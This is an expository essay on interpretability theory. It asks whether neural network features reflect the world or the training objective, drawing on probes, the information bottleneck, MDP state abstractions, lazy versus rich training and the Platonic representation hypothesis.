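# Task-relative and task-independent representations in neural networks, and what each means for interpretability

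## What it means for a feature to reflect the world or the training objective

A neural network produces an output by passing an input through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well on some measure. Nobody specifies what the activations should encode, but researchers keep finding recognisable properties in them, such as edges in a photograph or the tense of a verb. A network might encode such a property because it is part of the world that produced the data. It might also encode the property because doing so helped with the training task, in which case a network trained on a different task might encode the property differently or not at all.

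These explanations are hard to tell apart in large language models, because the world, the data and the model are entangled and hard to vary one at a time. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a small artificial case instead. Its world consists of 5,075 real cities. The networks receive each city only as a code, such as c_0865, and never receive its coordinates. One network learns to give distances between cities and another learns to give angles. A single internal map would serve both tasks, but they don't require the same map. Doubling the scale of a flat map changes every distance on it but no angles, so the angle network could manage without any representation of scale. The networks arranged the cities quite differently, although Park could recover coordinates from most of the networks, so "the same map" evidently has more than one meaning.

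### The terms

The *world* is the process and hidden variables that generate the data, regardless of what a network does with the data. Here, it consists of the cities and their coordinates. A *task* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network is meant to compute, such as from two city codes to a distance. The *objective* is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For Park's networks, it is the error in predicting the next character of a line like "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". All the networks share that form of objective, but the characters they have to predict depend on the task, so a new task changes what training rewards.

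Besides the world and the training objective, a feature may come from the network's architecture or its learning rule (the procedure that updates the weights). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Two networks may have similar features because they share an architecture or a learning rule. If these vary along with the objective, researchers cannot tell which of them caused a difference in features.

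In the minimal sense used in engineering, a *representation* is the vector of activations that a network assigns to an input at a given layer. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts this with the sense used in the philosophy of cognitive science, where an internal state represents something only if it helps explain what the system does.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in its activations. Longitude is a feature of the distance network if shifting the activations along one line corresponds to moving a city east. Usage varies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the activations, whether or not it means anything to a person. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability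 Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion over the term to a failure to separate the content of a representation (longitude) from its vehicle (the direction that carries it), as philosophers do. This distinction is essential for comparing networks, because two networks can encode the same property along unrelated directions.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations, such as a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the fifth layer. Park uses probes to define when a network has learned a world representation. Suppose the world contains entities e₁ to e_N, and each entity eᵢ has hidden attributes zᵢ. A network M has learned a world representation if there is a probe P such that P(M(eᵢ)) ≈ zᵢ for every entity.

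A probe finds only the variable its builder chose to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require choosing variables in advance. It learns a large dictionary and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of its entries. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into directions with coefficients. This can be written as h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, each φᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and αᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*. In a city network, for example, one latent might be active only for cities in Japan.

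A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make a chat model more likely to refuse requests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction that successfully steers refusal may be only one of several ways the model encodes it.

### Two claims that can fail

The task-independent claim is that networks with different objectives form similar features because they learn about the same world. It predicts that changing the objective will change the features little. The claim fails if the angle network lacks features that the distance network has, or arranges them differently, and this difference is larger than the difference between two distance networks that started from different random weights. Park found substantial variation even between two such distance networks.

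According to the task-relative claim, changing a network's objective changes which inputs it distinguishes and how it arranges them, even if the world stays the same. The claim would be undermined if networks whose objectives call for different distinctions all made the same ones. But if two tasks both require full coordinates, finding coordinates in both networks supports neither the task-relative nor the task-independent view.

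There is evidence that networks trained on different objectives learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues review studies that found similarities between networks trained on different datasets, between networks trained with and without human labels, and even between vision and language. They suggest that the internal structure of trained networks may primarily reflect the structure of the data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this idea and proposes that all capable models converge on one shared representation of reality. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far the similarity extends, and that it depends heavily on the measure used.

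The same network can have some features that reflect the world and others that reflect the training objective. By the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to cluster each class's examples tightly around a single point, which is called neural collapse. The task defines the classes, so if the same photographs were sorted by location instead of by subject, different ones would cluster together. The early layers of image networks, by contrast, contain edge detectors, and edge-selective cells also appear in the visual cortex, which was not trained to classify labelled photographs. Task-dependence may also vary between features at the same layer, or between levels of detail, as when two city networks represent continents similarly but neighbouring towns differently. Asking whether a network's representations are task-relative therefore requires specifying the layer, feature and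 level of detail.

If features are largely task-independent, a probe or dictionary built on one model has a fair chance of working on another. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues warn, insights into one model may apply only to its family and task. Detecting a model's goal, the outcome its behaviour is directed at, requires internals that depend on the training objective, because internals that were the same under every objective would contain no information about what training had made the model pursue.

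### Presence, arrangement and use

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions about a feature: whether the information is present in the activations, how the network arranges it there, and whether the network uses it.

A feature's presence is the easiest property to establish and to over-interpret. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.4% for a matching network trained on an equal amount of ordinary text with mixed tenses.

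The network encoded tense even though the objective didn't require it, but this is weaker evidence for task-independence than it appears, because these networks began with word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues gave the same kind of network random word vectors instead, and trained it on the full dataset, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 84% to 60%. Much of the information had come from the earlier training. A feature that is irrelevant to the latest objective may therefore still depend on an earlier one, which matters for any model trained in several stages. Accuracy with random vectors was still ten points above chance, which suggests that some incidental encoding happens even without the earlier training.

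Arrangement concerns the geometry of the activations, meaning which inputs lie close together and how much of the total variation a feature accounts for. A feature's share of the variation can be a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, and the final step was the same kind of linear classification for each. Yet in the layer just before that step, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

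The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. By a standard measure of geometric similarity, the network that computed both features was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature, although it had a feature in common with each. Similarity between two networks can therefore reflect which features were easiest to learn rather than a shared representation of the world.

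Use is the most demanding of the three. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the layout of the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a person finding their way around the city exploits only the information about the streets. Yetman accordingly credits a system with a representation only if the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the internal state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

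Harding adds that a representation should be capable of being wrong. Suppose a language model rejects a grammatical sentence about dancing waltzes, and someone explains the error as the model misclassifying "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if the model relies on parts of speech, which one can test by correcting the encoded part of speech and checking whether the model then accepts the sentence.

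Finding a feature in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not produce it, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, that supports a causal claim, but only for the conditions tested. Steering also gives causal evidence, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this evidence is fragile because the effects depend on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the architecture.

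The two positions look different at each of these levels. Task-independence is most plausible for presence, since a network can contain information for reasons unrelated to its task, but it also means least there. When a network uses information, it always uses it for some purpose. For example, the angle network may well contain the scale of the map, but it has no use for it.

### Discovery or construction

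The empirical dispute reflects an older one about whether successful theories describe real structure or merely organise experience well enough to predict it. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, applies this older dispute to neural networks. Structural realists hold that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose them on experience to organise and predict it. Culcu derives a testable prediction from realism, namely that networks that discover real patterns should converge across architectures. The paper also reports that machine learning research leans towards idealism, but this finding rests on five papers coded by one person, which is too little evidence to support a claim about the field.

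The main argument for realism about features draws on the philosophy of science, where realists hold that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts this reasoning to explanations of networks to treat the features in those explanations as real.

Several different sets of features can successfully describe the same activations. Depending on the experimenter's settings, a sparse autoencoder will break the same activations into fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition, and think different decompositions suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Joshi and colleagues make a compatible point about evidence. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised,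 look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, tests on a network narrow the explanations down to those that the tests cannot distinguish, so what can be recovered may differ from what exists.

Agreement between networks does not settle what their features represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) invoke a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and occasionally to horses in bad light, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Finding a second network that responds the same way would not help. They think the content of a state depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it, and they question whether it makes sense to assess content apart from any task. On their reading, convergence supports the more modest conclusion that models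 trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) offers a middle position by applying the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to linguistic structure in minds and networks. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A moving shape in the grid consists only of these cells, yet anyone who tracks the shape can predict what the grid will do. Grammar could be real in a network in the same sense, even if no circuit is dedicated to it.

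This middle position seems the most useful for interpreting experiments, because a feature can reflect the world without being task-independent, or the reverse. The distance between two cities is as much a fact about the world as their coordinates are, so a network that encodes distances only because its objective requires them still represents something real. A feature could also appear in every network only because they all share an architecture, even if it corresponds to nothing in the world. In either case, only experiments can show whether features survive a change of objective, and a fair experiment depends on knowing beforehand which distinctions each objective requires.

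## Working out what an objective requires a network to represent

We can work out what an objective requires a network to represent by listing the possible states of the world and the correct output for each. Grouping together the states that always require the same output gives a *partition*, a division of the states into classes. A network can treat states within a class as the same without losing accuracy on the task, but if it merges states from different classes, it will get some outputs wrong.

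### Sufficient and minimal representations

Information theory makes this idea exact. The mutual information I(a; b) is the average number of bits that knowing a provides about b. Let x be the input, y the output the task requires, and z a representation the network computes from x. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call z *sufficient* for the task if I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning that z keeps all the information in x about y. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(x; z).

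Sufficiency alone rules out very little, since an exact copy of the input is always sufficient. Minimality is what removes nuisances, which are variables that affect the input but carry no information about y, such as the lighting in a photograph when the task is to name the object. For any nuisance n, Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient representation satisfies

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

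The right-hand side is the information z contains beyond what the task needs. If this excess is zero, z contains no information about any nuisance; otherwise, some nuisance accounts for all of the excess except a remainder that is usually negligible. A sufficient representation therefore contains as little information about nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

Minimal representations aren't unique, because any one-to-one recoding of z is equally sufficient and minimal. Sufficiency and minimality determine which information a representation contains, but not how that information is arranged.

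In noisy data, hardly any two inputs predict exactly the same thing about y, so an exact partition would merge almost nothing. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives the rarity of exact minimal sufficient statistics as the reason for the *information bottleneck*, which replaces the exact requirement with a trade-off. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a compressed version x̃ of the input that minimises

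I(x̃; x) − β I(x̃; y).

The first term penalises detail about the input, the second rewards information about y, and β sets their relative weight. At β = 0 all inputs share a single code, and as β grows the encoding becomes arbitrarily detailed. In the optimal solution, the probability of assigning input x to code x̃ is proportional to p(x̃) exp(−β D), where D measures how much predictions about y based on x differ from those based on x̃. Inputs that lead to similar predictions about y therefore tend to share a code, even if they look very different.

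The choice of y determines what information the code must keep. Tishby and colleagues use the example of speech, where y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity. Recordings of two people reading the same sentence aloud can share a code if y is the transcript, but they need different codes if y is the speaker's identity.

### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small world in which a walker moves along a line of up to five positions, numbered from 1 at the left. The walker starts at position 1. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the line. A network reads the moves so far and predicts the next one, but is never given the walker's position.

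At position 1 the legal moves are stay and right, and at position 5 they are left and stay. All three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4. So for a single prediction, the network only needs to distinguish three classes: left end, middle and right end. If the five positions are equally likely, specifying the position takes 2.32 bits but specifying the class takes only 1.37, so a minimal representation would discard almost a bit.

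The classes depend on the data as well as the rules. If the walker turned back more often at position 4 than at position 3, the correct probabilities would differ, so a network trained to predict the next move would have to distinguish the two positions even though the same moves were legal at both.

Three classes are not enough for the network to stay accurate over a whole sequence. Suppose it remembers only that the walker is in the middle, and the walker then moves left. A second move left is illegal if the walker was at position 2, because it has reached the end of the line, but legal if it was at position 3 or 4. The network can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, two moves right are legal from position 3 but not from position 4. Every pair of positions differs in which continuations are legal, so the network has to track all five.

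This is an instance of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest such description of a world, any two distinct states differ in at least one legal continuation, although the shortest continuation that distinguishes them may be many moves long. The paper also proves that a model recovers the full set of legal sequences if and only if it correctly identifies the legal next tokens after every legal sequence. The two answers for the walker are therefore consistent, since one prediction requires only three classes while getting every prediction right requires five positions.

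The architecture determines where a network has to represent the five positions. A recurrent network, which carries a single state vector from one step to the next, must keep the position in that vector. A transformer can attend to all the earlier moves, so it could compute the position in a middle layer, by subtracting moves left from moves right, and pass only the three classes to its last layer. If a probe failed to find the position in the last layer, the network might still have computed it in an earlier layer.

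Training may also enforce a required distinction only weakly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that doesn't use the state of the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes an illegal prediction only when some column is already full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a valid next move for more than 99% of states, even though it represents nothing about the state of the game.

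Real networks trained on the five-position line seem to retain some trace of the three classes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five architectures, and the top prediction of each was legal 100% of the time. This is a weak test, since a network could pass by always predicting staying put, which is legal everywhere. After fine-tuning on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat two positions more alike if the same moves were legal at both.

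### A grid with a goal

The walker's network only predicts. For a network that acts, the usual description of the world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses a 2×2 grid as its introductory example. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the goal is at the top right. The agent can move up, right, down or left, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

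A network that predicts the next state from the current cell and an action must distinguish all four cells, because no two lead to the same places under every action. A network that predicts *state value*, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally from then on, can make fewer distinctions. Both cells beside the goal have a value of 1, because the reward is one move away, so the network can represent them identically. The start has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the goal has a value of 0 because the episode is over.

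A network that only has to choose the optimal action needs a different partition. It must move up from the cell below the goal and right from the cell to the left of the goal, so it has to distinguish these two cells. Up and right are equally good from the start, so the start can be grouped with either cell. The objective therefore doesn't even determine a single coarsest partition, and two networks could solve the task perfectly with different ones.

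The table also lists *action values*, the discounted reward for taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards.

| Cell | State value | Optimal action | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | up or right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Below the goal | 1 | up | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Left of the goal | 1 | right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

In the same world, a network trained to output state value must distinguish the start from both of its neighbours, but it can represent the two neighbours identically. A network trained to output the optimal action must distinguish the neighbours from each other, but it can represent the start identically to one of them. Comparing the two networks can therefore test the task-relative view, which predicts this difference in their representations, against the task-independent view, which predicts that the difference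 won't appear.

Reinforcement learning has formal names for these kinds of merging. Two states s and t are *bisimilar* if, for every action a, they give the same immediate reward, r(s, a) = r(t, a), and the same probability of moving into each class C of bisimilar states:

Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), summing over the states s′ in C.

Bisimulation keeps every cell in the grid separate. For example, the cells below and to the left of the goal are both one step from it, but bisimulation distinguishes them because moving up earns a reward of 1 from the cell below and nothing from the cell to the left.

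An *MDP homomorphism*, which Ravindran and Barto proposed in 2001, fixes this by allowing actions to change names from state to state. It maps each state s to an abstract state f(s), and each action a available in s to an abstract action g(s, a), so that rewards and the probabilities of moving between abstract states stay the same. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the two cells beside the goal. If up also swaps with right, and down with left, every reward and transition matches. The four cells therefore reduce to three abstract states: the start, the pair beside the goal, and the goal. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that the definition reduces to bisimulation if actions have to keep their original names.

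The reduction is useful because the smaller problem has the same values as the original. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that this holds for all value functions, not only the optimal one. An agent can solve the three-state problem and then translate "move to the goal" back into up or right, depending on the cell. That translation still requires knowing which cell the agent is in, so a complete agent can't discard the distinction between cells altogether.

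*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of state groupings in which bisimulation is the finest and grouping by optimal action is the coarsest. Grouping by state value alone doesn't fit this hierarchy, because it merges the two cells beside the goal, which even the coarsest grouping separates.

### From exact classes to graded similarity

Few networks trained by reinforcement learning output only a state value. DQN, a standard algorithm, trains a network to output a value for each action. In the grid, it must output 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 for the cell below the goal, and 0.9, 1, 0.81 and 0.9 for the cell to the left of the goal. The numbers are the same but their order differs, so the network cannot give the two cells identical activations in the layer before its output. It might still represent them similarly, for example by encoding "one step from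 the goal" strongly and the direction of the goal weakly.

PPO, another standard algorithm, trains a network to choose actions and estimate state value, often with shared layers. The start has a different state value from its neighbours, and the neighbours require different actions from each other, so the shared layers must distinguish every cell. DQN and PPO thus require the same partition of this grid, and their representations of it can differ only in degree. This is why Halvagal and colleagues compared the similarity of activations when they studied the two algorithms in a larger maze.

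Exact classes are also fragile. Suppose a move up from the cell below the goal fails 1% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. The value of that cell falls from 1 to about 0.999, so the exact definitions no longer group it with the cell to the left of the goal. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) criticizes every exact equivalence on these grounds, since a tiny change in the transition probabilities can break it. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance based on bisimulation, which varies smoothly with the probabilities and bounds the error in value that comes from merging states. Such a distance is a more realistic prediction to compare with trained networks, because similarity between activations is also a matter of degree.

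### Why the requirement is only a lower bound

The partition an objective requires is the least a network must distinguish, but the network can distinguish more. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, tested how much more with what they call the *functional information bottleneck*. Mutual information is very hard to estimate in neural networks, so they instead trained one probe to recover what the task needs, which tests sufficiency, and another to reconstruct the entire input, which tests minimality. If both succeed, the network has kept much more than it needed.

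In the simplest task Kalburge and Lengyel used, a network estimates a hidden quantity from two noisy cues. Each cue is the activity of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall strength is a nuisance variable that changes from trial to trial. An ideal observer would reduce the 100 numbers to a posterior, the probability of each possible value of the hidden quantity given the cues. Kalburge and Lengyel compared the trained networks with one they had built to hold only the posterior and with a "copycat" that passes its inputs straight to its hidden layer. The posterior could be recovered from the trained networks, but for the most part so could the inputs, about as well as from the copycat. The trained networks had therefore reformatted their inputs without discarding much, and the same was true when the task was to add two hidden quantities.

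The copycat illustrates what Kalburge and Lengyel call the readout fallacy. The raw input contains everything needed to compute the posterior, so a powerful enough probe can compute it from a copy of the input. Such a probe's success is therefore no evidence that the network computed the posterior itself.

These networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so they had room to keep everything. Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks with only 13 hidden units to track a moving quantity over 40 time steps. Limited capacity forced these networks to discard some of the older measurements, but they did so far less selectively than the optimal method, even with five units, so their representations weren't minimal. The posterior was also harder to recover from them than from either comparison network.

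Achille and Soatto's theory suggests when to expect more compression. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, and the last layer is still sufficient, the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances. Narrow layers also promote compression, as does noise between layers, such as from dropout, which switches off random units during training. Kalburge and Lengyel gave their static networks a single hidden layer, and they name depth, dropout and noise as factors still to investigate. Their results therefore show that training on a task doesn't guarantee minimality, but deep, noisy networks might still approach it.

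For some objectives, theory also predicts what a network will discard. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) analyse training without labels, in which a network learns to represent two altered views of the same input alike, such as two recoloured crops of a photograph. They prove that, in an idealised setting where the network has r uncorrelated features of equal variance, the optimal network keeps the r features that are most stable between views. These features support a later task to the extent that a weighted sum of them can reproduce the task's ideal predictions. A network trained on recoloured photographs of faces might therefore preserve whether someone is smiling but discard their hair colour. Because the number of features is limited, the theory predicts exactly what the optimal network represents, rather than only the minimum it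 must represent. The way researchers alter the images is effectively part of the objective.

### The same function from different representations

Even networks whose tasks require nearly the same information may arrange it differently, as Park's distance and angle networks did. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much this arrangement can vary in the simplest network with a hidden layer. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and h = W₁x is the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the hidden representation from h to Qh. For example, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't affect the output, but makes that unit dominate the measured distances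 between inputs.

The hidden layer can also carry input information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it. This means the hidden representations can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations into the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly, but the similarities between items in its hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy.

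Some conditions remove this freedom. If a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the training data completely determine the pattern of similarities between inputs, and the hidden representation can vary only by rotation or reflection. The same is true if the network minimises ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains all the training inputs, so that the activations are small instead of the input weights. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. In the hierarchy example, the solution with small activations reflects only the hierarchy, while the one with small weights reflects both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. Even a task-specific representation in this sense can therefore contain structure that comes from the data.

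Braun and colleagues then asked what might favour these solutions, and found that robustness to noise in the weights does. Errors in W₂ are multiplied by the hidden activations, and errors in W₁ are multiplied by W₂, so noise raises the loss least when both the activations and the output weights are small. For suitably scaled noise, only the solutions with the smallest activations and output weights minimise the expected loss. Good performance on new inputs and robustness to noise in the inputs don't favour these solutions, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how it is split between the layers.

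The exact results apply to two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the function. They describe which solutions exist, whichever algorithm finds them. But nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the representations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set. Training alone would be very unlikely to find such a solution. Methods that keep weights small, such as weight decay, push towards task-specific solutions, and gradient descent may do the same even without them.

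This result makes it hard to tell from two networks' hidden representations whether they compute the same function. They may compute the same function with different representations, and even if their representations are similar, their later layers may use them differently. Changes in representation can also make probes inaccurate. When Braun and colleagues moved a linear network at random among solutions with identical outputs on the training data, a linear decoder trained on the original hidden representation quickly became inaccurate.

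### Lazy and rich training

The size of a network's initial weights partly determines how much training changes its features. In *lazy* training, the hidden features stay close to their random starting point, and the network fits the task through small adjustments that together produce the right output. In *rich* training, the features change substantially and come to reflect the task.

A network with one hidden unit shows why the initial weights matter. Its output for an input of 1 is the product of two weights, w₁w₂. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. If both weights start at 10, the product must rise from 100 to 101, so each weight grows by about 0.5% and the hidden unit's response barely changes. If both start at 0.01, each must grow about a hundredfold. In a network with many hidden units, growth on this scale is greatest in the directions that help with the task, so the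 hidden layer takes on the task's structure.

Braun and colleagues trained a digit classifier from small random weights, and it learned a task-specific representation, which was similar for images of the same digit. A wide network with large initial weights might learn to classify digits while its hidden layer remained mostly a random transformation of the pixels. That layer's features would reflect the architecture and the inputs much more than the objective.

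Lazy training could therefore be mistaken for task-independence. Two lazy networks with the same architecture and different objectives may have similar hidden layers because neither objective has changed those layers much. The simplest check is to measure similarity both before and after training, as Halvagal and colleagues did. If the networks were already equally similar with random weights, their similarity after training is no evidence that training led them to the same representation of the world.

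## Why networks with different objectives might still form the same representation

An objective sets the minimum distinctions a network must make, but the network can represent them in many ways. If networks with different objectives still form similar representations, something else must be making them similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the similarity comes from the world, and that networks with different objectives, and even with different kinds of data, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

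The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows and mistake them for reality. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same events. A vision network and a language network can each model their data better by capturing how those events relate to one another, so as the networks improve, they should come to represent those relationships in the same way.

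Huh and colleagues compare networks by their *kernels*. A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, in which the entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is the inner product ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ of their activation vectors. Two networks agree if their kernels match, even if their individual neurons don't correspond. For example, a vision network and a language network agree on apples and oranges if the similarity between the pictures in the first is about the same as the similarity between the words in the second.

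The hypothesis is that capable networks represent things in similar ways, and that these shared representations model reality. Whether the similarity is evidence that they model reality depends on why the representations are similar.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues' main explanation is that each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so fewer will work as tasks are added. In the 2×2 grid, a network that outputs only state value or only the best action can merge two cells, but a network that outputs both has to keep all four cells separate. Language modelling may have a similar effect on a much larger scale, since predicting the next word of a recipe requires different knowledge from predicting the next word of a legal contract.

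But this argument does not fully support the hypothesis. Additional tasks determine which distinctions a network makes, but linear networks like those of Braun and colleagues can arrange those distinctions in many ways, even with many outputs. Two networks' sets of workable representations can also both shrink without overlapping, as might happen if one network learns a hundred board games and the other a hundred driving tasks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the optimal configurations as becoming sparser as goals become more complex, which is a weaker claim than that there is only one. Park's world of cities allows a controlled test because the number of tasks can vary while the world stays fixed.

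Another proposed cause is capacity. If there is one best representation, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones, which may each fall short in different ways. The argument depends on that condition. When the networks have different objectives, it also depends on those objectives having similar optimal solutions, which is close to what the hypothesis is meant to establish. A larger network can also learn more of the alternative representations. Huh and colleagues recognise this problem and ask what would stop a network with billions of parameters from learning an overly complicated representation unlike any other network's.

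One proposed explanation is that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks. Some of the bias comes from deliberate choices such as weight decay, and some from training itself. However, the simplest solution depends on the task. The simplest way to represent state value in the grid is to merge the two cells beside the goal, so a bias toward simplicity would make that network discard information about the world. The bias therefore favours agreement only between networks whose tasks already require much the same information.

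Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that networks can form the same representation for a different reason. They study deep linear networks, each a stack of trainable weight matrices between fixed matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, which may differ in width and depth, learn to produce the same outputs from differently transformed versions of the same inputs. This is a simple model of learning from two modalities. Because there is only one task and each network's optimal solutions all compute the same function, neither the number of tasks nor the simplicity of the function can favour one solution over another. Almost none of these solutions give the two networks matching kernels.

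What selects the matching ones is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. Its random steps act approximately like an extra penalty, so that training minimises

E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights and η is the step size. For each weight matrix, the size of the gradient is the size of the incoming activations multiplied by the size of the error signal coming back. Shrinking one tends to enlarge the other, and the best compromise fixes each hidden layer up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at this optimum, every layer of one network has the same kernel as every layer of the other, up to a constant factor. The proof concerns the optimum of the penalised loss and does not establish that SGD always reaches it.

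The same analysis predicts when networks will form different representations. Weight decay can cause this, even though it makes the weights simpler in the sense of smaller. Suppose two networks with two layers each have to output a pair of coordinates, but one receives the first coordinate multiplied by four. Under weight decay alone, this network undoes the multiplication in two equal steps, halving the coordinate in each layer. Its hidden layer therefore still stretches that coordinate by a factor of two, while the other network's hidden layer does not stretch it.

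The two networks' representations also fail to agree if the networks have to output differently transformed versions of the same labels. Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment had yet confirmed this prediction. It is important to whether representations are task-relative because, in the model with the strongest proof of convergence, the representation stays the same when the form of the input changes but not when the required output changes.

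### Similarity as pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues also propose a candidate for what networks converge on. They derive it for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events, where a sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a caption. A *contrastive* learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn independently.

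Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations from within a short time window are a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how common each is overall. If a fraction p of the training pairs really did occur close together, the pair (a, b) arises that way with probability p P(a, b), and by independent draws with probability (1 − p) P(a) P(b). The best possible learner therefore gives the log odds

log [p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b))] = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

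The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If red and orange each make up 10% of observations, they would form 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they form 3% instead, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The last term is the same for every pair.

The learner computes its log odds as an inner product between the representations of the two observations. At the optimum, then,

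⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is a constant. In other words, the learner represents two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance.

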